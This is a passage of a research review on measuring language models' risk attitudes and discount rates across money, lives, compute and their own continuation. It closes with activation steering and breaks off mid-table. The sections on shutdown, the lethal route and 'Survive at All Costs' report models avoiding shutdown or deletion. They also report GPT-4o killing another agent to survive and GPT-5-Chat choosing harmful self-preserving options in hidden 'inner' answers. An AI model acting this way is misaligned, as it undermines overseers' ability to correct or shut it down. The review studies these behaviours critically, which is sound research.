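Comparing levels of risk aversion across domains requires a common unit. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, always offered a sure outcome or a 50/50 gamble between a low outcome L and a high outcome H. They expressed the certainty equivalent as a position between the two:

u = (certainty equivalent − L)/(H − L).

A risk-neutral model has u = 0.5, and a risk-averse one has a lower value. In one scenario, a pension fund manager chooses between a sure annual return and a 50/50 chance of 12% or 2%. A model that is indifferent between a sure 5.5% and the gamble has u = 0.35. The researchers compared each model's answers in the scenarios with its answers to bare numerical gambles of the same size and spread, so a difference shows the effect of the scenario.

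Six scenarios concerned human affairs: medicine, investment, farming, transit, education and conservation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, only the pension investment produced answers clearly different from those they gave to bare numbers. They were close to risk-neutral on both medicine and transit. Another seven scenarios concerned AI systems. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the 13 scenarios.

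This is better evidence of domain generality than a stable ranking, because the level stays about the same. But Mikaelson and colleagues argue that this stability comes from a calculation rather than a disposition. A model that calculates expected values and picks the option with the larger one will give the same answer whether the outcomes involve patients or bus passengers.

A comparison with older models supports this. Across 21 conditions, the scenario shifted the answers of GPT-4o in 10, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13. It shifted their successors' answers in at most one. The older models could usually calculate the expected value too, but they more often gave a different answer because of details in the scenario. Among answers that did maximise expected value, the share that made no use of the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

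When several models are all close to risk-neutral, they also differ little from each other, so their ranking can easily change from one domain to another. Sun and colleagues may have found clearer differences between models because their tasks did not state the odds, so the models could not simply calculate the answer. Their models were also older.

The investment exception could reflect learned financial advice. In a sample answer, Claude Opus 5 noted that the risky fund had the higher expected return but chose the safer one because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. Such an answer may be sensible. People's caution also varies between similar decisions. *Pure Risk* (2026) cites a finding that households are more risk-averse when choosing deductibles for home insurance than for car insurance.

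A single risk-aversion parameter can fail to describe a model's choices even within finance. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles that paid half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the expected value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. Under constant relative risk aversion, that share should not change with the stakes. Fitting the formula separately gives a γ of about 0.4 at the lowest stakes and 1.1 at the highest. The prompt stated the expected value, so poor arithmetic does not explain the difference.

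### DOSPERT scores by domain

DOSPERT covers everyday risks that gambling tasks leave out. In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models the original version, which has ten items per domain and a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). They converted the scores to percentages of the maximum, so the lowest possible score is 20%.

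| Model | Ethical | Health and safety | Financial | Recreational | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 20 | 36 | 52 | 64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 22 | 48 | 54 | 52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 | 28 | 46 | 66 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 32 | 50 | 58 | 68 |
| GLM-4 9B | 22 | 28 | 48 | 70 | 62 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 68 | 68 |
| Moonshot v1 | 20 | 26 | 48 | 78 | 74 |
| Vicuna 7B | 28 | 46 | 52 | 74 | 70 |
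| GPT-4o mini | 22 | 32 | 60 | 78 | 68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 | 36 | 64 | 82 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 44 | 78 | 74 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | 52 | 80 | 80 | 68 |

All 12 models scored higher on financial risks than on health risks, and none scored higher on ethical risks than on health risks. Social and recreational scores were usually the highest. The activities differ between domains, so this pattern does not show that the models' risk attitudes do. Someone with a single attitude to risk would still rate smoking a pack of cigarettes a day differently from moving to a new city, because smoking has a worse balance of risks and benefits.

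The order of the models is more informative. The τ calculated from these scores, adjusted for ties, is 0.79 between financial and health risks, 0.60 between financial and recreational risks, and 0.21 between financial and social risks. A model's financial score therefore predicts its rank on health risks well but its rank on social risks poorly. The ethical scores hardly distinguish the models, since five of the 12 gave the lowest possible answer to every item.

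Rating habits could explain some of the agreement. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 questionnaires and tasks, including DOSPERT. When all or nearly all items pointed in the same direction, as they do on DOSPERT, a model that scored high on one item tended to score high on the others, with a mean correlation of 0.61. When half the items pointed the other way, the correlation was close to zero. But a habit of favouring high numbers should raise social scores too, so it does not easily explain why those scores follow a different order.

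To test stability, Zeng and colleagues gave six of the models the questionnaire five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total ranged from 38 to 40, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 54.8 to 55.6. Llama 3.2 3B varied the most, from 58 to 64. Only the ranges for ERNIE 3.5 and Moonshot v1 overlapped, so the differences between most of these models are larger than the variation between repeats. But every repeat used the same prompt, so a rating habit could also explain these stable differences.

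New items changed how the models ranked, even within the ethical domain. Zeng and colleagues wrote 106 new ethical items, many about minor offences such as standing on bus seats, and used a seven-point scale. ERNIE 3.5 had the lowest possible ethical score on DOSPERT, below GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on the new items it scored 32% of the maximum and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20%. The lowest possible score was 14%. GLM-4 and GPT-4 Turbo tied on DOSPERT but scored 39% and 16% on the new items.

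### Training on lotteries, testing on everyday risks

Changing a model's risk attitude in one domain and measuring it in the others is a more direct test of whether one underlying attitude produces the answers in all of them. Correlations between domains do not show this. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) ran such a test on Qwen2.5-7B in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They generated thousands of choices between two lotteries and used a formula with a known γ to determine which option the model should prefer. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

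They trained three versions with different values of γ. The second column shows what a chooser with each γ would pay for a 50/50 chance of $100 or $200, which has an expected value of $150. The last column shows each version's score on a separate questionnaire of 13 mostly financial questions, where a higher score means more tolerance for risk.

| Version | Value of the gamble | Correct choices on new lotteries | Financial questionnaire |
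|---|---|---|---|
| γ = −5 | $179 | 94% | 29.6 |
| γ = 0.71 | $144 | 90% | 26.7 |
| γ = 1 | $141 | 90% | 26.0 |
| Before training | – | – | 26.9 |

The training worked on new lotteries and carried over to the financial questionnaire, where the scores were in the same order as the parameters. The two risk-averse versions had nearly identical targets, so the useful comparison is between them and the risk-seeking version.

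Wang and colleagues then asked each version how likely it was to do each of the 30 activities on the shorter DOSPERT and how risky each seemed, averaging ten answers per item. The risk-seeking version had the highest financial risk-taking score. The versions differed relatively little in the ethical, health, recreational and social domains, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training on financial lotteries alone. Even the financial result may be narrow, since three of the six financial items are about betting a day's income.

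A general shift towards high numbers is an unlikely explanation, because the risk-seeking version gave higher ratings for taking financial risks but lower ratings for how risky activities seemed. The lower ratings also mean that the training may have changed both perceived danger and the willingness to accept it, two things Sun and colleagues tried to separate.

DOSPERT scores may also be less repeatable in some models than the earlier results suggest. Wang and colleagues describe reasoning models' answers as very volatile, though the ones they tested had only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

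### Where scenarios and questionnaires agree

In both the scenario tasks and DOSPERT, models that were more cautious with money tended to be more cautious about health. The rank correlation was 1.00 between the investment and triage scenarios and 0.79 between DOSPERT's financial and health items. However, the two studies tested different models, and DOSPERT's health items concern risks to the respondent's own body, which a model does not have, while triage concerns risks to other people. The ranking of models changed for navigation in the scenarios and for social risks in DOSPERT.

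The lottery training results are harder to reconcile with a single risk attitude across domains. If there were one, raising a model's tolerance for financial risk should have raised its tolerance for other risks by a similar amount. Models could still rank similarly by caution in each domain without a single underlying attitude. For example, a developer's safety training might make a model more cautious about both money and health, while lottery training might change little beyond financial choices. Wang and colleagues tested the trained models only on lotteries and questionnaires, so it is not known whether a model trained to take financial risks would also triage patients less cautiously.

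## Lives, compute and the model's own continuation

Money can earn interest and a saved life cannot, so it may be reasonable to discount the two at different rates. At 5% interest, $100 received today grows to $163 in ten years. Anyone who can save and borrow at that rate should take the $100 today unless they are offered more than $163 in ten years, however patient they are.

According to *Why wait?* (2026), people decide best by comparing their discount rate with the rate at which a good grows or shrinks while they hold it. Food perishes, so people should appear to discount it more steeply than money, even if their underlying discount rate is the same. In a questionnaire, however, interest makes money look more steeply discounted than it otherwise would, because the researcher holds the later payment and only the earlier one can earn interest.

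The curvature of utility also affects the measured rate. Suppose a chooser values any outcome about 1% less for each year of delay, counts every life equally, and has a utility of 2√x for money. The chooser would give these answers:

| Outcome | Amount in ten years as good as 100 now | Measured annual rate | k per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 110 | 1% | 0.00003 |
| Dollars, spent on arrival | 122 | 2% | 0.00006 |
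| Dollars, with saving and borrowing at 5% | 163 | 5% | 0.00017 |

All three rows describe the same chooser with the same time preference. In the second row, utility must rise by 10.5% to offset the delay, and because utility is the square root of the sum, the sum must rise by 22%. For a risk parameter γ below 1, the measured rate is roughly the underlying rate divided by 1 − γ.

There are also moral reasons to treat lives differently. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". A considerable number of economists support giving future and present utility equal weight, as Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024) note in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*. Someone with this view can still discount money, using a formula named after Ramsey:

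r = ρ + γg,

where ρ is the discount rate for utility itself and g is the growth rate of consumption. If people will be richer later, an extra dollar will do less for them. With ρ = 0, γ = 1 and 2% growth, the rate for money is 2%. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) stresses that the choice of discount rate is partly a moral judgment and partly a forecast. Nicholas Stern used a low rate and called for rapid cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a higher one and recommended slower cuts.

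*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a 2022 study that put adults' mean discount rate at about 0.33 a year and found them less patient about health than about money, which is not the pattern that interest rates would suggest. A model that imitated people might therefore discount health more steeply than money, while one that reasoned like the chooser in the table would discount money more steeply.

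An offer of 100 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) in five years is ambiguous, because it could mean today's chips or much faster ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model might value its own continuation only as a means to finishing a task, in which case it would stop valuing it once the task is complete or another system can take over.

### Exchange rates from forced choices

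Mazeika and colleagues' discount curves covered only money, but they put a much wider range of outcomes on one utility scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving $500,000, a 10% fall in global poverty, or the rescue of an AI company's model weights from deletion. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and allowed them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually with ten samples.

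Their utility model gives every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ_x is one point higher and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

To compare quantities, the researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to each good, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b. Setting the curves for two goods equal shows how many units M of good Y are worth as much as N units of good X:

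M = N^(a_X/a_Y) · exp((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y).

On this measure, GPT-4o traded about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. These rates come from the overall pattern of choices, and the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

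A single exchange rate exists only if the two curves have the same slope. If a_X is 25% larger than a_Y and the constants are equal, 10 units of X are worth 18 of Y, but 1,000 units of X are worth 5,600 of Y. A published ratio of ten to one therefore may not apply at every scale.

If the same utilities apply to gambles, the logarithmic curves also imply a risk parameter of γ = 1. A 50% chance of saving 100 people and a 50% chance of saving 10,000 would then be worth the same as saving 1,000 for certain, far below the expected 5,050. Mazeika and colleagues tested this assumption more generally by adding lotteries to the list of outcomes. They compared each lottery's utility, estimated from choices, with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, and found a smaller gap in more capable models.

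The same held for events with unstated odds. The utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, for example, should be an average over the possible candidates. For these events, the gap had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. But the result is an average error over many lotteries, so even a small error does not show that γ is 1 for lives, or that it is the same for lives and money.

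Utilities for states of the world can also reflect what those states lead to. In 20 two-step scenarios, the researchers gave two starting states different chances of ending well, such as 70% and 20%. Larger models valued the starting states more closely in line with their likely outcomes, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. A model's dislike of shutdown could likewise come from the consequences of shutdown rather than from valuing its own continued operation.

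### How far the exchange rates depend on the setting

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their utilities changed when they varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, or added long passages of unrelated software text. The utilities stayed highly correlated. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that none of these changes alters the model's task. They asked five models to make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those they got by asking the question alone. Their 50 outcomes included money, deaths averted, GPUs for an AI, and preventing the model's own shutdown.

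The overall ranking of outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the exchange rates between outcomes varied. To measure this, Trhlik and colleagues divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each setting and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. The table shows the median shift in these ratios when the second outcome was a sum of money.

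| Outcome valued against money | Against $1 million | Against $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Human life | 1.84× | 1.93× |
| AI resources and access | 2.31× | 2.24× |
| The model's own continuation or values | 2.17× | 2.36× |

The median shift across all pairs of outcomes was 2.47×. Some of this is sampling error, because the largest of five noisy ratios will always exceed the smallest. The ratios also become very unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which is where the researchers placed "no change".

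The shifts could be far larger in dollars than they look, though. Trhlik and colleagues say that the monetary value of a life can nearly double, which would be right if utility were proportional to money. But suppose utility rises with the logarithm of the amount, so that $1 has a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 6. If a life has a utility of 6 in one setting and 1.89 times as much in another, its monetary value rises from $1 million to about $220 billion.

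The setting changed whether some outcomes ranked above a life. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. In the video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other settings for none. The model's preferences may have changed between settings, or it may have been estimating what the person requesting the essay or script would want. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a rate measured in one setting does not reliably predict the rate in another.

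Another objection is that the answers have no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, classify these choices as stated preferences and call many of the outcomes abstract or unrealistic. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences affect anything else. They fitted utilities for seven models, mostly over lives saved in different countries, religions and species, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation was judged the best.

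When models worked for outcomes they preferred, their work won 51.2% of comparisons against their work for outcomes they ranked low (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Telling the models directly to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, so they could do better work. This is evidence against treating the utilities as goals, but weaker evidence against the exchange rates themselves, because both outcomes involved saving lives in three of the four domains, and a model could prefer one without having any reason to write a worse essay for the other.

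### Points at the cost of shutdown

The Thurstone-style utilities describe which outcome a model picks, but they don't show how much of some other goal it would give up. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested this with a game. The model's goal is to maximise points, and it receives 1, 2 or 3 points depending on which number it chooses. Choosing 3 also brings a penalty, such as a period of shutdown, rated from 0 (none) to 10 (the longest imaginable). The game extends one from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), by Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, in which the penalty was pain.

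The researchers gave eight models 50 separate trials at each of the 11 levels. They fitted a logistic curve to the share of trials in which each model chose 3, and defined the switching point as the level at which that share reached 50%. A lower switching point means a model gives up the extra point to avoid a less severe consequence. The table shows the five models whose choices changed significantly with at least one of three consequences.

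| Model | GPU reduction | Shutdown | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | no change | no change | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | below 0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | above 10 | above 10 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The levels mean different things for different outcomes, so comparing them across a row cannot show whether a model dislikes shutdown more than losing GPUs. The ranking of models within each column is more informative. Among the three models that switched within the scale for both GPU reduction and deletion, the ranking for one was the exact reverse of the ranking for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most averse to losing GPUs and the least averse to deletion, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the opposite. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, since random rankings would reverse this way one time in six. Still, the data give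 no sign of a general aversion that carries over from one outcome to the other.

GPT-4o's result for shutdown shows why the game needs a level of zero. The model's fitted probability of choosing 3 was only about 10% even when the prompt defined the shutdown as lasting no time. GPT-4o seems to have reacted more to the mention of shutdown than to how long it would last.

Only the deletion scale uses probabilities, which rise by 10 percentage points per level. If a model is indifferent between 2 points and 3 points with a probability p of deletion, and it values points linearly, then deletion is as bad for it as losing 1/p points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched at 45%, which makes deletion equivalent to losing 2.2 points. The equivalent loss was about 9.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and above 10 for Claude Opus 4.1. These values aren't risk parameters, because a risk-averse model that mildly dislikes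 deletion and a risk-neutral model that strongly dislikes it could switch at the same probability. The game has no delays, so it doesn't give a time parameter either.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck also tested human oversight, capability restrictions and an offer of free time, which brought the total to 48 combinations of model and outcome. They judged that only five showed coherent trade-offs and 26 showed none. The count of five may be too low, because a combination qualified only if the share of 3s moved in one direction at every level, so a single stray answer could disqualify an otherwise clear pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced capability restrictions, for example, its share of 3s ranged from 0% to 100%, but the researchers classified the trade-off as weak because the share did not move steadily.

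They also tested whether models avoid shutdown only because it would stop them from earning more points. If so, the avoidance should disappear in the last round. Telling the models that this was the final round barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 3 less often. Only GPT-5's results partly supported the instrumental explanation, because its response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant. But its slope hardly moved, from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final-round test used a fifth as many samples, so few that even the original slope would narrowly have missed significance. The original prompt also never mentioned further rounds, so the models already had little reason to preserve themselves for later.

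### A lethal route

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put models in control of agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of competition for food. Moving uses energy, and an agent dies when its energy runs out. The prompt contained no instruction to survive.

In one test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version and crossed a poison area in the other, where the prompt warned that stepping on the poison meant dying soon. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only 33% of the time when it was lethal. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied in both versions.

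All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. For a single model, a gap between six out of six and two out of six would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The same drop in three models is stronger evidence that the danger mattered.

It is less clear why it mattered. Agents that always complied advanced about 7 squares on the lethal route and 13 or 14 on the safe one, which suggests that the poison stopped them before they reached the treasure. An agent that turned back may have done so only because it judged that it could not finish the task. The test also has only one level of danger, so it shows avoidance, but estimating a risk parameter would require routes with, say, a 5%, 20% and 50% chance of death.

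Masumori and Ikegami used a different scenario to test the effect of calling the situation a game. Two agents stood next to each other with little energy left and no food in the world, and either could kill the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials. When they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, it attacked in 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 50% to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The other five models never attacked under either prompt.

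Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since they became rarer when the prompt described a game. GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without that description and in one of six with it, so the evidence for a difference is only suggestive. If the difference is real, one sentence about whether the stakes are real can also change the result more than most differences between models do.

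*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 1,000 scenarios. In each, the model chose between an ethical option that might lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that would preserve it. The model was told to give two answers, a "superficial" one for the user and an "inner" one that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat picked the harmful option in 0.9% of its superficial answers and 92.7% of its inner ones. The inner answers may reveal a hidden preference, or the model may be playing the part described in the prompt.

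Refusals make the models hard to compare. Several models almost never refused to choose, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused in 68% of cases and GPT-oss-120B in 99.6%, so GPT-oss-120B had only about four usable scenarios out of 1,000. The study measures how often a model chooses to preserve itself. Like the poison route, it gives neither a discount rate nor a risk parameter.

### A matched test of four outcomes

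No study appears to have fitted one discount function or one risk parameter to money, lives, compute and continuation in the same model. The five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested come closest, since they ranked all four kinds of outcome, but without delays or gambles. A matched test would offer the same choice in four versions:

| Outcome | Now | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 for a public fund | $1,000 × x for the same fund |
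| Lives | 100 people saved from a fatal disease | x people saved from the same disease |
| Compute | 100 GPUs for a year | x identical GPUs for a year |
| Continuation | 100 days of running, then permanent shutdown | a pause, then x days of running and permanent shutdown |

The prompt should say that the fund must spend the money as soon as it arrives, so that the money can't earn interest. The outcome has to be the lives themselves, because a donation to save lives can earn interest before anyone spends it. In the last row, the pause delays the model's running time without ending it early, which separates the effect of delay from the effect of deletion.

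Six delays from 30 days to 20 years would cover the short periods in the questionnaire and the long ones in the investment prompts. The later amount x should run from 50 to 100,000. Starting below 100 makes it possible to detect a model that ignores delay or prefers to wait, and the high maximum lets the test record a k of up to 0.14 even at 20 years. With 15 amounts, both option orders and ten samples per question, this takes 4 × 6 × 15 × 2 × 10 = 7,200 answers per model, fewer than a third of the calls in the 2026 experiment on choices and prices. Asking about every amount, instead of using binary search, would also show whether the answers switch only once.

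Curvature could still make the four rates differ. A second titration avoids this by keeping the quantity fixed and varying the probability, for example a chance p of saving 100 people today against saving 100 for certain in ten years. For a chooser who maximises expected utility, indifference means

p·u(100) = δ·u(100),

where δ is the discount factor and u(0) is set to zero. The utility of saving 100 people cancels, so p equals δ whatever the shape of u. The chooser in the first table would answer 0.905 for both lives and money spent on arrival, although the amounts they asked for implied rates of 1% and 2%.

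Estimating the risk parameter requires immediate gambles, such as an even chance of 50 or 150 units against a sure amount. A model with γ = 1 would accept about 87 units in place of the gamble, whether the units were thousands of dollars, people, GPUs or days of running. Researchers could then fit one γ to all four outcomes and check how much worse it predicts new choices than four separate values do.

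To control for refusal, the prompt should let the model decline, and the study should report how often it does for each outcome. Dropping the refusals could bias the comparison, since a model might decline only the hardest choices about lives. Researchers can instead calculate each discount rate twice, counting every refusal first as a choice of the earlier option and then as a choice of the later one. If the two rates are far apart, the data cannot support a comparison. Repeating the questions about a different AI system would help show whether a model is specifically declining to discuss its own shutdown.

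**Disbelief** is harder to control for, because a researcher cannot really offer 100 lives, and a model may assume the offer is not real. One check is to repeat every question with an added sentence calling the situation a game. If that sentence changes the estimates for shutdown but not for money, differences between the outcomes may come from how seriously the model takes each scenario. The test should also include questions in which both options have the same stakes, like the zero level in the points game, to catch models that react to the word "shutdown" alone. Asking the model how likely each outcome is would add some information, although the answer is a self-report. This would be most useful for the delayed options, where doubt that the outcome will happen can look like impatience.

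A last variation would let the fund save and borrow at 5%, to test whether the model has a reason for treating the outcomes differently. For the chooser in the first table, the measured rate for money would rise from 2% to 5% and the rate for lives would stay at 1%. If a model's rate for lives also rose, the model would probably be reacting to the mention of interest, since the fund's investments cannot make a life saved today worth more.

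## Questionnaire answers compared with risk-taking tasks

A questionnaire about risk-taking needs a few dozen short answers from a model, while a careful test of its decisions can need thousands of trials. The questionnaire can replace the test only if the answers predict the decisions, which they barely did for the people tested in Basel and Berlin. Three studies by an overlapping group of researchers examined whether the answers predict decisions in language models, all using the Columbia Card Task, which has 32 face-down cards.

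### Personality scores and the card task

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers planning and impulse control. The models then played the card task and took tests of bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion). Each model answered everything 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The table shows how each trait related to the number of cards turned. A positive coefficient means that models with higher scores turned more cards.

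| Trait | Direction expected from human studies | All 12 models | Six small models | Six large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | more cards | −0.43 | −0.66 | 1.51 |
| Conscientiousness | fewer | 0.76 | −0.31 | 3.54 |
| Extraversion | more | −0.66 | −1.89 | 1.05 |
| Agreeableness | fewer | −0.96 | −0.13 | −2.15 |
| Neuroticism | unclear | −0.79 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| Self-regulation | fewer | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

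None of these coefficients is significant at the 5% level. For all 12 models together, only agreeableness has the expected sign. The large models have four of the five expected signs, but at least four would match 19% of the time if each sign were random. The one significant result for risk-taking came from the four Qwen models, where higher self-regulation was associated with fewer cards. Across all the tests, about 24% of the associations were significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people.

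In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to adopt a self-regulated personality, using three versions of the prompt. The persona changed how the models described themselves but had no detectable effect on how they played. A rise of one standard deviation in the self-regulation score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by between 9 and 18. The same rise in the number of cards multiplied the odds by between 0.87 and 1.22, and none of those effects was significant.

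It isn't obvious that a self-regulated player should turn fewer cards, however. The prompt told the models to maximise their total points, and the number that does so depends on the board. Suppose there is one loss card, which costs 250 points and ends the round. After k safe cards, 32 − k remain, so the next card changes the expected score by

[(31 − k) × gain − 250]/(32 − k).

With 10 points per gain card, the expected gain from turning another card is positive for the first six cards and zero for the seventh. With 30 points per gain card, it is positive for the first 23. A player maximizing expected points would therefore turn 6 cards on one board and 23 on the other. A model that works this out will play the same way whatever personality it describes, so calculation could partly explain the missing effect.

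### Questions about the task itself

Broad personality traits are also weak predictors in people, rarely correlating above 0.20 with any specific behaviour. Intentions predict behaviour better. The psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior holds that the best predictor of an action is the intention to perform it in that setting, and in human studies intention and action correlate at about 0.47.

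In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the card game itself. The models rated how far they intended to follow a loss-averse or gain-seeking strategy, and then played. Neither part of the prompt told them to be consistent. Each model completed 54 runs, with each of the two strategies tested under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. The researchers scored how well the play fitted the strategy in the questions and, separately for each model, correlated that score with the stated intention.

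When the questions and the game were in the same session, the average correlation between stated intention and play was 0.22 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.30), so intention accounted for about 5% of the variation in play. The strongest Big Five correlations were only 0.06 to 0.07 on the card task and the tests of sycophancy and honesty, and none was distinguishable from zero. Some of the intention questions' advantage comes from their design, because they name the game and the strategy. Kocielnik and colleagues say they did this deliberately because they wanted to test specific wording.

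These correlations concern changes within one model from run to run. Someone choosing between models needs to know whether the models that describe themselves as more cautious also play more cautiously. The traits predicted behaviour somewhat better across models. Those with higher average neuroticism scores turned fewer cards on average (standardised coefficient 0.63, p = 0.003). Han and colleagues' coefficient for neuroticism was in the same direction but not significant. However, the card result is based on 11 models and is one of eight pairings of a trait with a task. Another pairing, between openness and bias, was significant in the opposite direction to the one expected.

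### One session or two

A correlation within one session can arise even if the model has no lasting attitude to risk. A model that really is cautious should endorse the loss-averse strategy, reject the gain-seeking one, and turn few cards in both cases. Its endorsement of a strategy should then correlate with how well that strategy fits its play, whether or not the questions and the game share a session.

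A model with no attitude to risk may still drift towards whatever strategy it has just read about. The questions and its answers are still in its context when the game begins, and a transcript in which a player has just declared a bold strategy is more likely to continue with bold play. In runs where the questions influence it more, such a model would state a stronger intention and also follow the strategy more closely. This is priming, and it should disappear in a new session.

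The card-task correlation was 0.22 in the shared session and 0.12 in separate sessions. The drop of 0.10 was not significant (95% interval −0.06 to 0.26), and the data are compatible with both no drop and the correlation disappearing. The card-task results therefore can't show whether the correlation in the shared session was due to priming.

In the same study's sycophancy test, priming was strong enough to matter. The correlation between intention and behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07 when the test was run in a new session. Several models almost never gave way to another person's opinion after answering questions about independent judgment, but gave way 75% to 100% of the time in a new session. An auditor who asked the questions and ran the test in one conversation would have judged these models independent-minded.

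Unreliable answers may explain part of the weak result for cards. Between the two kinds of session, the models' stated intentions correlated only 0.23 and their card choices 0.41. With measures this noisy, even a perfect link would produce a correlation of only about √(0.23 × 0.41) = 0.31. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.12 by 0.31 gives a rough estimate of 0.4 for error-free measures. This estimate is too high if priming caused some of the inconsistency, because the correction treats all of it as measurement error. Still, there may be a moderate link that a short questionnaire is too noisy to detect.

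The researchers also assigned the models 30 different characters to try to give them a steadier identity. This made the self-descriptions more consistent between sessions in most cases, but did not significantly change the link between intentions and card choices.

### Activation steering

A questionnaire and a card game are different prompts, so a mismatch between them might only mean that they put the model in different states. Kocielnik and colleagues addressed this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by making the same change inside the model during both. They used activation steering. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to these activations while the model is working. It proceeds in four steps:

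1. Run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as "Take maximum risks" and "Be extremely cautious", and record the activations.
2. Subtract the average for the cautious text from the average for the bold text. The difference is a direction. If there were only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for bold text and (1, 2) for cautious text, the direction would lie entirely along the first.
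3. Give the model a questionnaire item or a card game that contains neither text, and add the direction to its activations in the middle layers.
4. Repeat with the direction subtracted, and record the difference between the two answers, called the swing.

At each layer, step 3 changes the activations h to

h′ = h + ασv̂,

where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is how much the model's activations normally vary along it, and α is the dose. The main experiments used α = 1.

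Adding any list of numbers disturbs the output somewhat, so the researchers also steered each model with eight random directions. They counted a direction as moving an outcome only if its average swing went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for the random directions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. The outcomes were the card task, the balloon task, the Big Five Inventory and DOSPERT, the questionnaire about everyday risks. Each combination of method, model and outcome is a cell.

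### What each kind of direction moved

Nine methods of building a direction fell into three groups. Some used descriptions of a person, either a risk-taker or someone with the Big Five profile typical of risk-takers. Others used instructions for the task. The rest used the model's activations on many boards, subtracting those on boards where it chose few cards from those on boards where it chose many. The effects below are in multiples of the standard deviation of the random directions' effects.

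| Source of the direction | Questionnaire cells moved | Task cells moved | Median effect on questionnaires | Median effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
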